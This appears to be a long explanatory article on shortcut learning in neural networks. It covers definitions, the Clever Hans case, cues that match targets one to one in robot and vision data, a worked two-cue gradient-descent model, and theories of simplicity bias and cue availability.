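# Shortcut learning in neural networks: what happens when a cue and the target match one to one

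## What a shortcut is and how it differs from other errors

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a neural network predicts its training targets from a property of the input other than the one its designers meant it to use. A classifier built to recognise cows may respond to grass, because the cows in its training photographs mostly stand on grass. It labels those photographs correctly but fails on a cow on a beach. Other names for the problem include dataset bias, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, but the term is usable if one distinguishes between the data, the network and the test.

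A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is trained on pairs of an input, such as a photograph, and a target, which is the output the network should give for that input. The network computes an output, a loss function measures how far that output is from the target, and an optimiser (usually some form of gradient descent) shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. The loss depends only on the output and the target, so a correct answer of "cow" gives the same low loss whether the network responds to horns or to pasture.

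Developers then score the network on pairs that they held out of training. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the logic with mangoes. A shopper at the Groningen market wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good, and has a sample of mangoes bought and tasted earlier. A rule's training error is the share of these mangoes that it misjudges. The shopper cares about the chance of misjudging the next mango, and the standard theory connects the two numbers only by assuming that old and new mangoes are independent draws from the same distribution. A test is in-distribution if its held-out examples are drawn in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution if its examples are drawn differently, say from a market whose growers sell another variety, where brown skin may mean something else.

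### One training set, several rules

The standard illustration comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the subject its present vocabulary. They trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but because it had learned to rely on position, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when position no longer indicated the class.

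A cue is any property of the input that can be used to predict the target. These pictures contain at least three: shape, position and the number of white pixels, which differs because the moons are smaller than the stars. The designers wanted the network to classify by shape, so the rule from shape to class is the intended mapping. But three of the researchers point out in *Shortcuts*, a magazine version of the argument published in The Gradient, that position and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape. People expect it to because of what they know from outside the training data.

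Geirhos and colleagues sort rules into nested classes by the tests they pass. The widest class holds every possible rule, including useless ones. Some of these fit the training data, some of those also pass an in-distribution test, and fewer still give the right answers out of distribution. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails out of distribution. The classes for the stars and moons are below, and their entries follow from how the pictures are built.

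| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Positions shuffled | Sizes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Recall each training picture, guess otherwise | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by position | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

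The last two columns are both out-of-distribution tests, but they catch different shortcuts. A network that relies on position would lose no accuracy on the size test. A harsher kind of test, called a conflict test, makes the shortcut cue and the intended cue indicate different answers. With shuffled positions, the position rule still gets about half the pictures right by chance. If every star instead appears where the moons used to be, and every moon where the stars were, the rule gets every picture wrong.

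The method is much older than neural networks. In the early 1900s, a Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. Hans was right in 90 to 100% of trials, depending on the series, when the questioner knew the answer, and in at most 10% when the questioner did not. In trials with large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 cases where it could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 where it could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst found that anyone who knew the sign could stop the horse at will, which amounts to a conflict test.

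His first attempts had gone less well because von Osten initially allowed only small blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could be certain whether Hans had peered round them. Von Osten counted those trials as "not seen", so the horse appeared to answer about half the questions correctly without seeing anyone, and seemed not to need visual signs. An out-of-distribution test that removes the cue only some of the time can therefore miss a shortcut.

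### Overfitting, memorisation, spurious correlation and underspecification

In-distribution tests are designed to detect overfitting, but a network that relies on a shortcut can pass them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) produced an extreme case of overfitting by training an Inception-type image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures but only 9.78% on the test pictures, where blind guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, it also reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on the test. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not proof of overfitting or of a shortcut. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the harmless kind of perfect fit "benign interpolation".

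Memorisation concerns single examples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes the usual measure, which is due to Feldman. It is the probability that a network trained on the whole data set gives an example its label, minus the probability that it does so after training on everything except that example. A high score means that the network could not have learned the label from the rest of the data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a cat picture labelled "chair", which a network would call a chair only if that very picture was in its training set. With a shortcut, the score stays near zero. If any one star is removed from the toy data, a network can still learn the position rule from the others.

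Memorisation can help a shortcut persist, though, as *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simulation explained in terms of cows on grass and camels on sand. The background agreed with the animal in 90% of the training examples, and the simulation scaled up the background signal so that the model would learn it first. When the examples had no individual noise, the model could lower its loss on the other 10% only by shifting its weight to the animal, and it learned the intended mapping. When each example had its own random noise, the model used that noise to memorise the exceptions one by one. Its loss fell to zero, so training no longer pushed it to learn about the animal, and it failed on new cows on sand.

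In statistics, a spurious correlation is a correlation between two things that have no causal link. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely, for a correlation between the target and something irrelevant to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes the correlation, which is a property of the data set, from a shortcut, which occurs when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Suppose that every photograph of a waterbird in a collection bears the photographer's signature and no photograph of a landbird does. The spurious correlation exists before any model is trained, but a network takes a shortcut only if it uses the signature to classify the birds.

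*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part must carry information about the target that the core part lacks in training, but none in deployment. This definition fits cases where the intended cue is noisy or incomplete, but not the stars and moons example. There, shape completely determines the class, so position adds no information and does not count as a spurious feature, even though the network used it and failed.

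D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, draw a distinction that explains the gap. In some cases, using the unintended cue makes predictions on the data more accurate. Dermatologists, for example, draw ink marks around lesions they judge cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that is not in the photograph, so the most accurate predictor for such photographs has to use the ink. In other cases, the intended cue is sufficient on its own, but an unintended cue predicts the data equally well. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks with equally good held-out scores. The stars and moons are an example of this second kind, as is any training set in which an unintended cue matches the target one to one and the intended cue is sufficient.

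Networks with nearly equal test scores can differ much more on other images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score was a poor guide to its score on the corrupted pictures. Underspecification is therefore a property of the data and the training procedure together, while a shortcut is a property of one particular network. An underspecified procedure may produce the intended mapping by chance. A shortcut can also arise without underspecification, as with the ink marks, when the data directly reward it.

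### Whether the word describes the network or its designers

Every definition so far depends on what somebody intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". In the bird photographs, a network that looks at the water behind the birds takes a shortcut if the task is to sort them by anatomy. But if the task is to sort them by the habitat in which they were photographed, the water is the legitimate cue, and relying on webbed feet would be the mistake. Hans's responses to tiny movements of the head would likewise have been correct if his trainer had wanted a horse that obeyed them.

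Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. The reason was that the correlation does not generalise in 44% of papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it can harm people in 28%, and that it is unlike human judgement in 18% (a paper could count more than once). Only 12 papers relied on causation, the textbook criterion. Bell and Wang also describe an ImageNet picture of a person holding up a tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet has a label for tench but none for angler, so the person counts as irrelevant background only because of the choice of labels.

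One objection is that "shortcut" seems to describe the designers' intentions rather than the network. If the designers change their minds about what the network should do, a network that was taking a shortcut can count as doing its job, even though its weights are the same. The network lowered its loss, which is all it was trained to do.

This is correct as an account of blame, but the usual reply, that failure on an out-of-distribution test is measurable, also has merit. Accuracy on the shuffled stars and moons dropped to chance, regardless of what anyone had hoped for. That the output follows position is a fact about the network, and we can test it without referring to anyone's hopes by moving a star to a moon's position, keeping its shape the same, and checking whether the output changes.

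The reply still depends on someone's intention, because somebody has to choose the test. Bell and Wang note that no rule holds up under every possible change of distribution, and researchers seldom state which changes they have in mind. A "natural" shift might mean photographs from another city or from another continent. Geirhos and colleagues themselves require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution. White noise is out of distribution for a network trained on photographs, but it fails this requirement because it has no right answers. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) adds that standard benchmarks may build in notions of spuriousness that suit some uses and not others. According to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), when the data allow more than one solution, a network may get a high out-of-distribution score by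 accident and could still fail unexpectedly elsewhere.

Calling a cue a shortcut seems best understood as making two claims. The first is that the network's output depends on the cue, which an experimenter can check by changing that cue and holding the others fixed. This check requires examples in which the cue and the target don't match, and a training set may contain none. The second claim is that depending on the cue is a mistake for a given use, which no experiment on the network can settle.

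## When a cue and the target match one to one

In some training sets the cue and the target agree in every example, so the data can't be used to tell which rule a network has learned. Suppose a robot arm works at four tables, each with a different coloured cloth and the same four objects: a cup, a spoon, a lemon and a bottle. In the training demonstrations, the written instruction is always to pick up the cup at the red table, the spoon at the blue one, the lemon at the green one and the bottle at the white one. The designers want the robot to follow the instruction, but a robot that ignored it and chose the object by the colour of the cloth would reproduce every demonstration just as well.

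### The definition in terms of information

Let Y be the target (which object to lift), S the feature that the designers want the network to use (the instruction) and C the unintended cue (the colour of the cloth). The correspondence is exact if there are two functions, f and h, such that

Y = f(S) = h(C)

in every training example. Here f is the intended mapping and h is the possible shortcut.

Information theory can measure how much each input contributes. The entropy of the target, H(Y), is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally common actions has 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the cue C is known. In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) describe one task that labels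 dogs 0 and cats 1, and another that does the reverse. If both tasks are equally common, a picture of a dog leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its label, but if there is only one task, the picture leaves none.

The conditional mutual information I(Y;S|C) is the further drop in uncertainty when someone who already knows C also learns S. It cannot be larger than the uncertainty that was left, H(Y|C). An exact correspondence therefore implies two equations:

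H(Y|C) = 0 and I(Y;S|C) = 0.

At the four tables, the instruction adds 0 bits once the scene is known, and the cloth adds 0 bits once the instruction is known. The equations are symmetrical, so they don't show that S is the intended feature.

These equations require only a function from cue to target, so several cue values may share a target. In the stars and moons example, there were four corners but only two classes. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* gives a medical example. Each participant has many segments of brain recordings and one diagnosis, which other participants share, so identity determines diagnosis but not the reverse. The researchers trained a classifier only to recognise the participants, then looked up the diagnosis of each predicted participant. This perfectly separated people with major depression from the others.

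A one-to-one correspondence is stricter because the target must also determine the cue, so H(C|Y) = 0. The cue then never varies within a class, and the network has only one association to learn per class. Whether the pairing is one-to-one depends partly on how finely we divide the cue. In the stars and moons pictures, it becomes one-to-one if we treat the two diagonals as the cue instead of the four corners. Merging all cue values that share a target always makes the pairing one-to-one, so an argument about the one-to-one case carries over to any cue that determines the target.

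Some formal measures of spuriousness are zero when a cue and the target match one to one. In *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) divide the information that two features hold about a target into four parts: what only the first feature has, what only the second has, what both have, and what emerges only when they are combined, as with a public and a private key. They propose to measure the spuriousness of a data set by the information that only the unintended feature has. At the four tables, the cloth and the instruction share all 2 bits, so the measure is zero, just as it would be if the cloths were random. The definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* excludes one-to-one matches for the same reason. Such measures show when the data favor the unintended cue. A value of zero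 means that they don't, but it isn't evidence that they favor the intended feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* takes the better view that a correlation can be spurious even when its coefficient is one.

### Class cues, identifiers and redundant inputs

The simplest kind of correspondence links a cue to a whole class. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) arrange images in a grid with, for example, three colours along one side and three shapes along the other. They train only on the diagonal, where each colour occurs with one shape. Both colour and shape then predict the label perfectly, and only the six remaining combinations can show which one a network uses. A network that uses only colour scores 100% on the full grid if the correct answer is the colour, but one in three if it is the shape, because each colour appears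 with its training shape in only one of its three cells.

A cue can also belong to a single example. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, put meaningless identifiers on images and their captions. A network trained to match images with captions could then do so by comparing identifiers, without learning anything about what the images show. Unlike memorising the training pairs, the rule "choose the caption with the same identifier" also works on new pairs if they carry identifiers too. If the task were to sort the images into classes, an identifier unique to each image would help only with memorisation, since a new image's identifier would have no known class.

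In other cases, the match is between two inputs that the designers supply on purpose. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that this is common in robot data because people tend to record one task repeatedly in a fixed scene. If a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet", so it adds almost no information. The designers cannot remove the images, because the robot needs them to find the handle. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, therefore split what the camera records into a part the robot needs for the task and an irrelevant cue, such as the viewpoint. The intended policy combines the needed part with the instruction, while the shortcut policy combines it with the cue. At the four tables, both policies use the position of the cup, but the shortcut policy uses the colour of the cloth instead of the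 instruction to decide that the cup is what to lift.

Redundant inputs also occur in meta-learning, where a network receives a few solved examples of a new task and should use them to solve more examples of that task. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which a network must tell how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. For an unfamiliar object, only the solved examples show that position. But if there are few objects in training, the network can recognise each one and recall its standard position. The solved examples then add no information, and the network may never learn to use them.

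### Why the loss cannot separate the rules

If the loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples and on their targets, and the intended mapping and the shortcut give the same outputs for all of those examples, then both rules have the same loss. The loss therefore provides no reason to prefer the intended one. Scimeca and colleagues prove this for the coloured shapes. Every setting of the weights that classifies the whole grid correctly by colour has zero loss on the diagonal, and so does every setting that classifies it correctly by shape, although no setting does both.

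Mixtures of the two rules fit equally well, as a small model shows that Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SCAP*, use to study robot training. An instruction D is either +1 or −1, and the target equals D. A visual cue Z always equals D in training. The network predicts aZ + dD, where a and d are the weights on the cue and the instruction. Since Z = D, the prediction is (a + d)D, and the training loss is

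½(a + d − 1)².

The training loss is zero whenever a + d = 1, so a network can fit the training data perfectly by relying only on the instruction (a = 0, d = 1), only on the cue (a = 1, d = 0) or equally on both (a = d = ½). The conflict test reverses the cue, so that Z = −D. For any network with zero training loss, the loss on this test is 2a², which is 0 for the network that uses only the instruction, ½ for the one that uses both equally and 2 for the one that uses only the cue. The network that uses only the cue gives the opposite of the right answer every time.

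More data of the same kind would not help. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, consider the set of all rules whose error on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Two such rules can disagree on at most a share 2ε of examples from that distribution, including held-out ones, so an in-distribution test is as uninformative as the training loss for telling them apart. Given one classifier that relies on the animal and another that relies on the background, a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them.

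One objection to the premise about the loss is that real training involves more than fitting outputs to targets. Developers often add a regulariser, a penalty on the network's weights or internal activity, which can favour one of two rules that fit the data equally well. In the rotation task, Yin and colleagues reasoned that a network which has memorised every object's standard position must store more information in its weights than one which reads the solved examples. They penalised that information, and their networks adapted to new tasks much better, whereas standard regularisers had not solved the problem. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations (2020)* similarly compares how large a linear model's weights must be to fit the data through the unintended feature or through the intended one. But a regulariser distinguishes between rules by their size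 or complexity, so it helps only when the intended rule is smaller or simpler, which at the four tables would require reading a sentence to be simpler than detecting the colour red.

What a network learns also depends on where training starts. In *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) describe two settings of the weights that both have zero loss, and the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches. Training stops once the loss is low enough, so a network that has already fitted the data with a shortcut isn't trained to learn anything else. They give the example of a reader who can solve every puzzle in two second-hand chess books without learning chess, because one book has red arrows that give away the solutions and the other has the solutions written in by hand.

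The chess books also show a gap in the argument, because the arrows help with only one book while chess helps with both. A standard loss averages over all the puzzles and so discards this difference. Parascandolo and colleagues use the difference by updating a weight only when the different sources of data would largely push it in the same direction. This works because the shortcut differs between the books. If both had the same red arrows, the correspondence would be exact across the whole training set, and comparing the books would not help separate the arrows from chess.

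Both rules give the same outputs once fully learned, but a network in the middle of training has not finished learning either. It may already detect the colour of a cloth reliably while still reading the instruction poorly, so its outputs, and therefore the loss, depend on which input it uses. Training can thus favour one cue over another that predicts the target equally well. Which cue it favours depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules sooner than others that fit equally well. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a network goes wrong when this bias does not match the feature that truly predicts the target.

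A network therefore does not necessarily take the shortcut when the shortcut and the intended solution give the same loss. Rajendran and colleagues trained networks on handwritten characters in fixed groups of five whose labels never changed, so the networks could have memorised the labels and ignored the solved examples. With training stopped at the right time, all of them still reached 98% accuracy on the test set. Gerigk and colleagues trained several robot models on the same two tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint, and some followed the viewpoint while others never did. The data were consistent with both behaviours, and each model's architecture and earlier training influenced which one it learned.

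The conditional mutual information between instruction and action describes the data and cannot show which input the robot uses. At the four tables, it is zero even for a robot that reads only the instruction, because the cloth already determines the instruction. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the vanishing information in the instruction theoretically prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction.

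### Exact and nearly exact correspondences

Exact matches between a cue and the target are common in constructed data sets but rare elsewhere. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because a single exception makes the loss of the two rules differ. Benoit and colleagues measure how close a data set is to an exact match by its "spurious ratio", the share of examples on which the unintended rule gives the right answer. A ratio of 1 is a complete correlation, but their theory also covers ratios close to 1.

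Suppose that, in the four-table example, the demonstrators ask for every object equally often at every table, and the action follows the instruction. The cloth then carries no information about the action, and the instruction adds the full 2 bits. For cases between this one and a one-to-one match, suppose that the demonstrators draw the instruction at random from the four in a share e of the demonstrations. One draw in four still gives the usual instruction for that table, so a rule that uses only the scene fails on 0.75e of the examples and scores 1 − 0.75e.

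| Share re-paired at random (e) | Score of the scene-only rule | Information the instruction adds | Exceptions per 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 |
| 1% | 99.25% | 0.08 bits | 75 |
| 10% | 92.5% | 0.50 bits | 750 |
| 100% | 25% | 2 bits | 7,500 |

The scores are for an in-distribution test. On a test that pairs every table equally often with every instruction, the scene-only rule scores 25% in all four rows.

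At e = 1%, the loss favours the intended mapping, which still scores 100%. But its advantage is only 0.75 percentage points, and a developer who saw a score of 99.25% might well blame mislabelled data for the rest. The 75 exceptions are spread over twelve unusual pairs of table and instruction, with about six demonstrations for each. A large network could memorise them one by one, as happened in the simulation by Bayat and colleagues, and reach zero loss while still relying on the scene for everything else. So when the correspondence is only nearly exact, the strict argument fails because the data contain evidence for the intended mapping, but the practical problem remains because a network can fit nearly all the data without using that evidence.

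Noise can even make the shortcut fit the training data better than the intended rule. Suppose that e is 1% and that typing errors make 2% of the written instructions name the wrong object, while the recorded actions are still right. The scene-only rule is then wrong on 0.75% of the examples and the instruction-only rule on 2%, so relying on the scene gives a lower loss. *Freeze then Train (2022)* gives a similar theoretical result. In its model, standard training is guaranteed to produce features that remain useful under a changed distribution only if the intended feature is less noisy than the unintended one.

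Variety in the data offers only limited protection against shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) consider a dataset with two equally large parts that share no viewpoints or instructions. They measure the match between viewpoint and instruction on a scale from 0 to 1 and derive the value 4/(D + 4), where D is the sum of the entropies of viewpoint and instruction within each part. If each part has one viewpoint and one instruction, D is 0 and the match is 1, the one-to-one case. If each part has two equally common viewpoints and two equally common instructions, D is 4 and the match falls to one half. However, the viewpoint still identifies which part an example comes from, and so rules out half of the instructions. Removing that information requires recording the same instructions from the viewpoints of both parts.

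Experiments suggest that making a cue less predictive of the target changes what networks learn, at least while the cue stays less predictive. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks (2026)* reports tests with artificial textures that predicted the class of an image. When the texture was highly predictive early in training, networks did well on images whose texture matched the class but often failed when the two conflicted. They did better on the conflicting images when the texture had been just as visible but less predictive. Degrading the images did not reliably help if the texture still predicted the class. On photographs, further training on data in which the shortcut worked well could quickly undo the benefit of a less predictive cue.

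## Which cue a network learns when several fit equally well

When two cues both predict every target, rules based on either cue have the same loss, so which rule the network learns depends on the course of training. Lin and colleagues work this out in full for their two-cue model of robot training. The network predicts aZ + dD, where Z is a visual cue and D is the instruction. The target is D, and Z always equals D in training. If the network learns faster from Z than from D, Z ends up with most of the weight.

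### Why the faster cue takes most of the weight

The network stores a number w and computes the weight a = κw, where κ is a fixed gain. A gain above 1 makes the visual signal stronger than the instruction, whose gain is 1.

Let r = 1 − a − d be the share of the target that the prediction still lacks. Gradient descent changes each stored number in proportion to its effect on the loss. For the instruction, this means that d grows at the rate r. A change in w moves the output κ times as far, so w grows at the rate κr, and each unit of that growth adds κ units to a. The gain therefore counts twice. Writing g for κ², we get

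rate of change of a = g × r, and rate of change of d = r.

Both weights start at zero and a always grows g times as fast, so a = gd at every moment. Growth stops when r reaches zero, which means a + d = 1. Putting gd in place of a gives (g + 1)d = 1, and so

a = g/(g + 1) and d = 1/(g + 1).

If g is 4, the weights end at 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, which halves the remaining error at each step.

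| Step | Visual weight a | Instruction weight d | Training loss | Loss with the visual cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.845 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.031 | 1.051 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.175 | 0.008 | 1.163 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | 1.280 |

The last figure is the conflict loss, 2a² = 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. With the cue reversed, the network outputs −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6 times the right answer, so the output always has the wrong sign. The training loss falls at every step while the conflict loss rises.

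In this model, the instruction's weight would reach 1 if the network were trained on the instruction alone. With the visual cue also present, the weight stops at 0.2 because the visual cue has already removed the error that would have kept increasing it.

A conflict test that only counts right and wrong answers would exaggerate the difference between the cues. If g were 1.1, the weights would be nearly equal, at about 0.52 and 0.48, but the sign of the output would still follow the visual cue every time.

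The starting point matters too, because training divides the remaining error between the cues in the ratio g to 1. If d started at 0.5 and g were 4, the visual cue would gain 0.4 and the instruction 0.1, so the instruction would finish ahead at 0.6. Lin and colleagues use this property when they mask inputs in an earlier stage of training. It may also partly explain why robot models with different earlier training followed different cues in the experiments by Gerigk and colleagues.

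### Colour beats size, shape and orientation

The two-cue model takes the speed ratio g as given. Scimeca and colleagues tested which cues have an advantage in practice by training networks on small computer-drawn figures whose colour, size, shape and orientation varied together, so any one of the four was enough to predict the class. They compared a plain feed-forward network, the image network ResNet20 and a vision transformer, training each from ten random starting points.

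All three networks relied on colour, scoring close to 100% on a test grid labelled by colour. On grids labelled by any other cue, the feed-forward network and the transformer scored 33.3%, which is what a colour-only rule gives with three classes. ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer indicated the class, size became the dominant cue. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, but these preferences were weaker than the one for colour. None of these three cues fully explained the networks' perfect scores on matched photographs, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

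Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for colour to the space of possible weight settings. Training is more likely to end at a colour rule if more starting points in this space lead to one. To get networks that used the less preferred cues, they trained ResNet20 on the full grid with labels for one cue at a time. They then shifted each network's weights in a random direction and retrained it on the matched data. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after a large shift, while those that had used shape, size or orientation gradually moved to colour as the shifts grew. They also traced a path of weight settings with zero training loss from a colour network to an orientation network. The networks along this path used colour until close to the orientation end.

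Scimeca and colleagues argue that colour rules take up so much of the space because they are simple. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can compute this in general, so they instead used the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet20 that could learn the labels with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation. Earlier theory suggests that the probability that random weights produce a rule falls exponentially with the rule's complexity.

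The complexity ranking fits ResNet20's preferences well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a parameter count for ResNet20 measures how hard a cue is for ResNet20, which nearly restates the preference it is meant to explain. The theory also concerns randomly drawn weights, and gradient descent may favour some rules for other reasons. In the shift experiment, shape ranked ahead of size, the reverse of their order in the complexity ranking.

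### Simple rules or strong signals

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple rules before complex ones. Researchers first used it to explain why networks generalise well. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) credits a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues with drawing attention to the harm it can do, including when the simpler cue is less predictive.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes Shah and colleagues' best-known test, which joins two pictures into one. One half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a car or a truck. Every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a truck, so the digit and the vehicle match exactly. Shah and colleagues found that the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle made no difference, and larger networks, regularisation, ensembles and adversarial training did not reduce this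 reliance on the digit.

This could mean that the networks learned nothing about vehicles, or that they learned about them but gave the digit more weight. Replacing one half of the picture may not distinguish these cases. In the two-cue model with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, reversing the weaker cue changes the output from 1 to 0.6, which leaves the predicted class the same. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* supports the second explanation. It treats the leading spectral components of the trained networks as their most important features, and on that basis finds that the networks generally do respond to the vehicle half.

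*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Tsoy and Konstantinov put a digit in the corner of small photographs. They trained some layers of a network on photographs whose digit indicated the class, and the rest on photographs whose digit was uninformative. By comparing error rates on clean tests, they estimated what each group of layers contributed to the failure. The early layers mostly encoded the digit, while the later layers mostly lost information about the object in the photograph. A network can thus lose information about the weaker cue in its internal layers, as well as giving that cue less weight in the final classification. Tsoy and Konstantinov interpret this as support for either simplicity bias or excessive regularisation, so the result does not distinguish between the two.

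Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use networks' preference for simple rules to predict how the amount of data affects which features a network learns. They compare learning to sending the targets as a compressed message, in which the sender must describe a rule and then whatever the rule gets wrong. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the whole message only if it shortens the description of the errors by more. That reduction grows with the number of examples. In their experiments on partly artificial data, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

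In the example of the four tables with coloured cloths, suppose the rule for following the instruction takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the rule for going by the cloth. Under this theory, if the demonstrators re-pair 10% of the demonstrations at random, the instruction rule saves about 0.5 bits per demonstration, which makes up for its extra length after about 2,000 demonstrations. At 1%, it saves under 0.08 bits per demonstration and needs roughly 13,000. When the match is exact, it saves nothing, so no amount of data makes up for the extra length.

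Description length does not fully explain which cue a network learns, because networks also choose between cues whose rules are equally simple. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the target) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They made pictures that each contained a circle and a square, with each figure's colour indicating the class with 90% reliability. The rule "go by the circle's colour" is no simpler than "go by the square's colour", yet the image network ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as they enlarged it relative to the square. At a size ratio of four, the network favoured the circle even when the square was more reliable.

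In a second set of experiments, they used lists of 100 numbers instead of pictures to control availability more precisely. They either amplified a cue, which resembles raising the gain κ, or passed it through layers of random nonlinear transformations. Both changes affected which cue the networks used. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the intended cue, networks relied on it too heavily, although it was right 85% of the time and the intended cue was right 90% of the time. This over-reliance was greater in deeper networks.

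The researchers in these experiments set the size, amplification and depth of a cue before training, so "availability" can help explain which cue networks end up using instead of just being another name for it. Simplicity looks like one of several sources of availability, since burying a cue makes the rule for reading it more complex, while enlarging a circle does not.

The two-cue model is linear and strongly biased, but Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks were nearly unbiased. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that amplification causes a bias in networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, but not in linear ones. The results differ because the cues in their experiments sometimes disagreed. With such data, a linear model has a single best combination of cues, and rescaling a cue does not change how much that combination relies on it. When the cues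 always agree, infinitely many combinations are equally good, and the gain determines which one training reaches. A linear network that is nearly unbiased on ordinary data can therefore still favor the more available cue when cues and target match one to one.

### Whether the loss function is to blame

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute shortcut learning to the loss function in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy, also called log-loss. For targets of +1 and −1, an example's margin is the network's output times the target, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, even after every answer is right. On data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent therefore heads towards the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give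 every example a margin of at least 1.

In one demonstration, each example is a list of 300 numbers. The first is a shortcut multiplied by 10, the second is the target itself, and the rest are noise. The shortcut agrees with the target in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy in training but under 40% on the test, even though every input contained the target.

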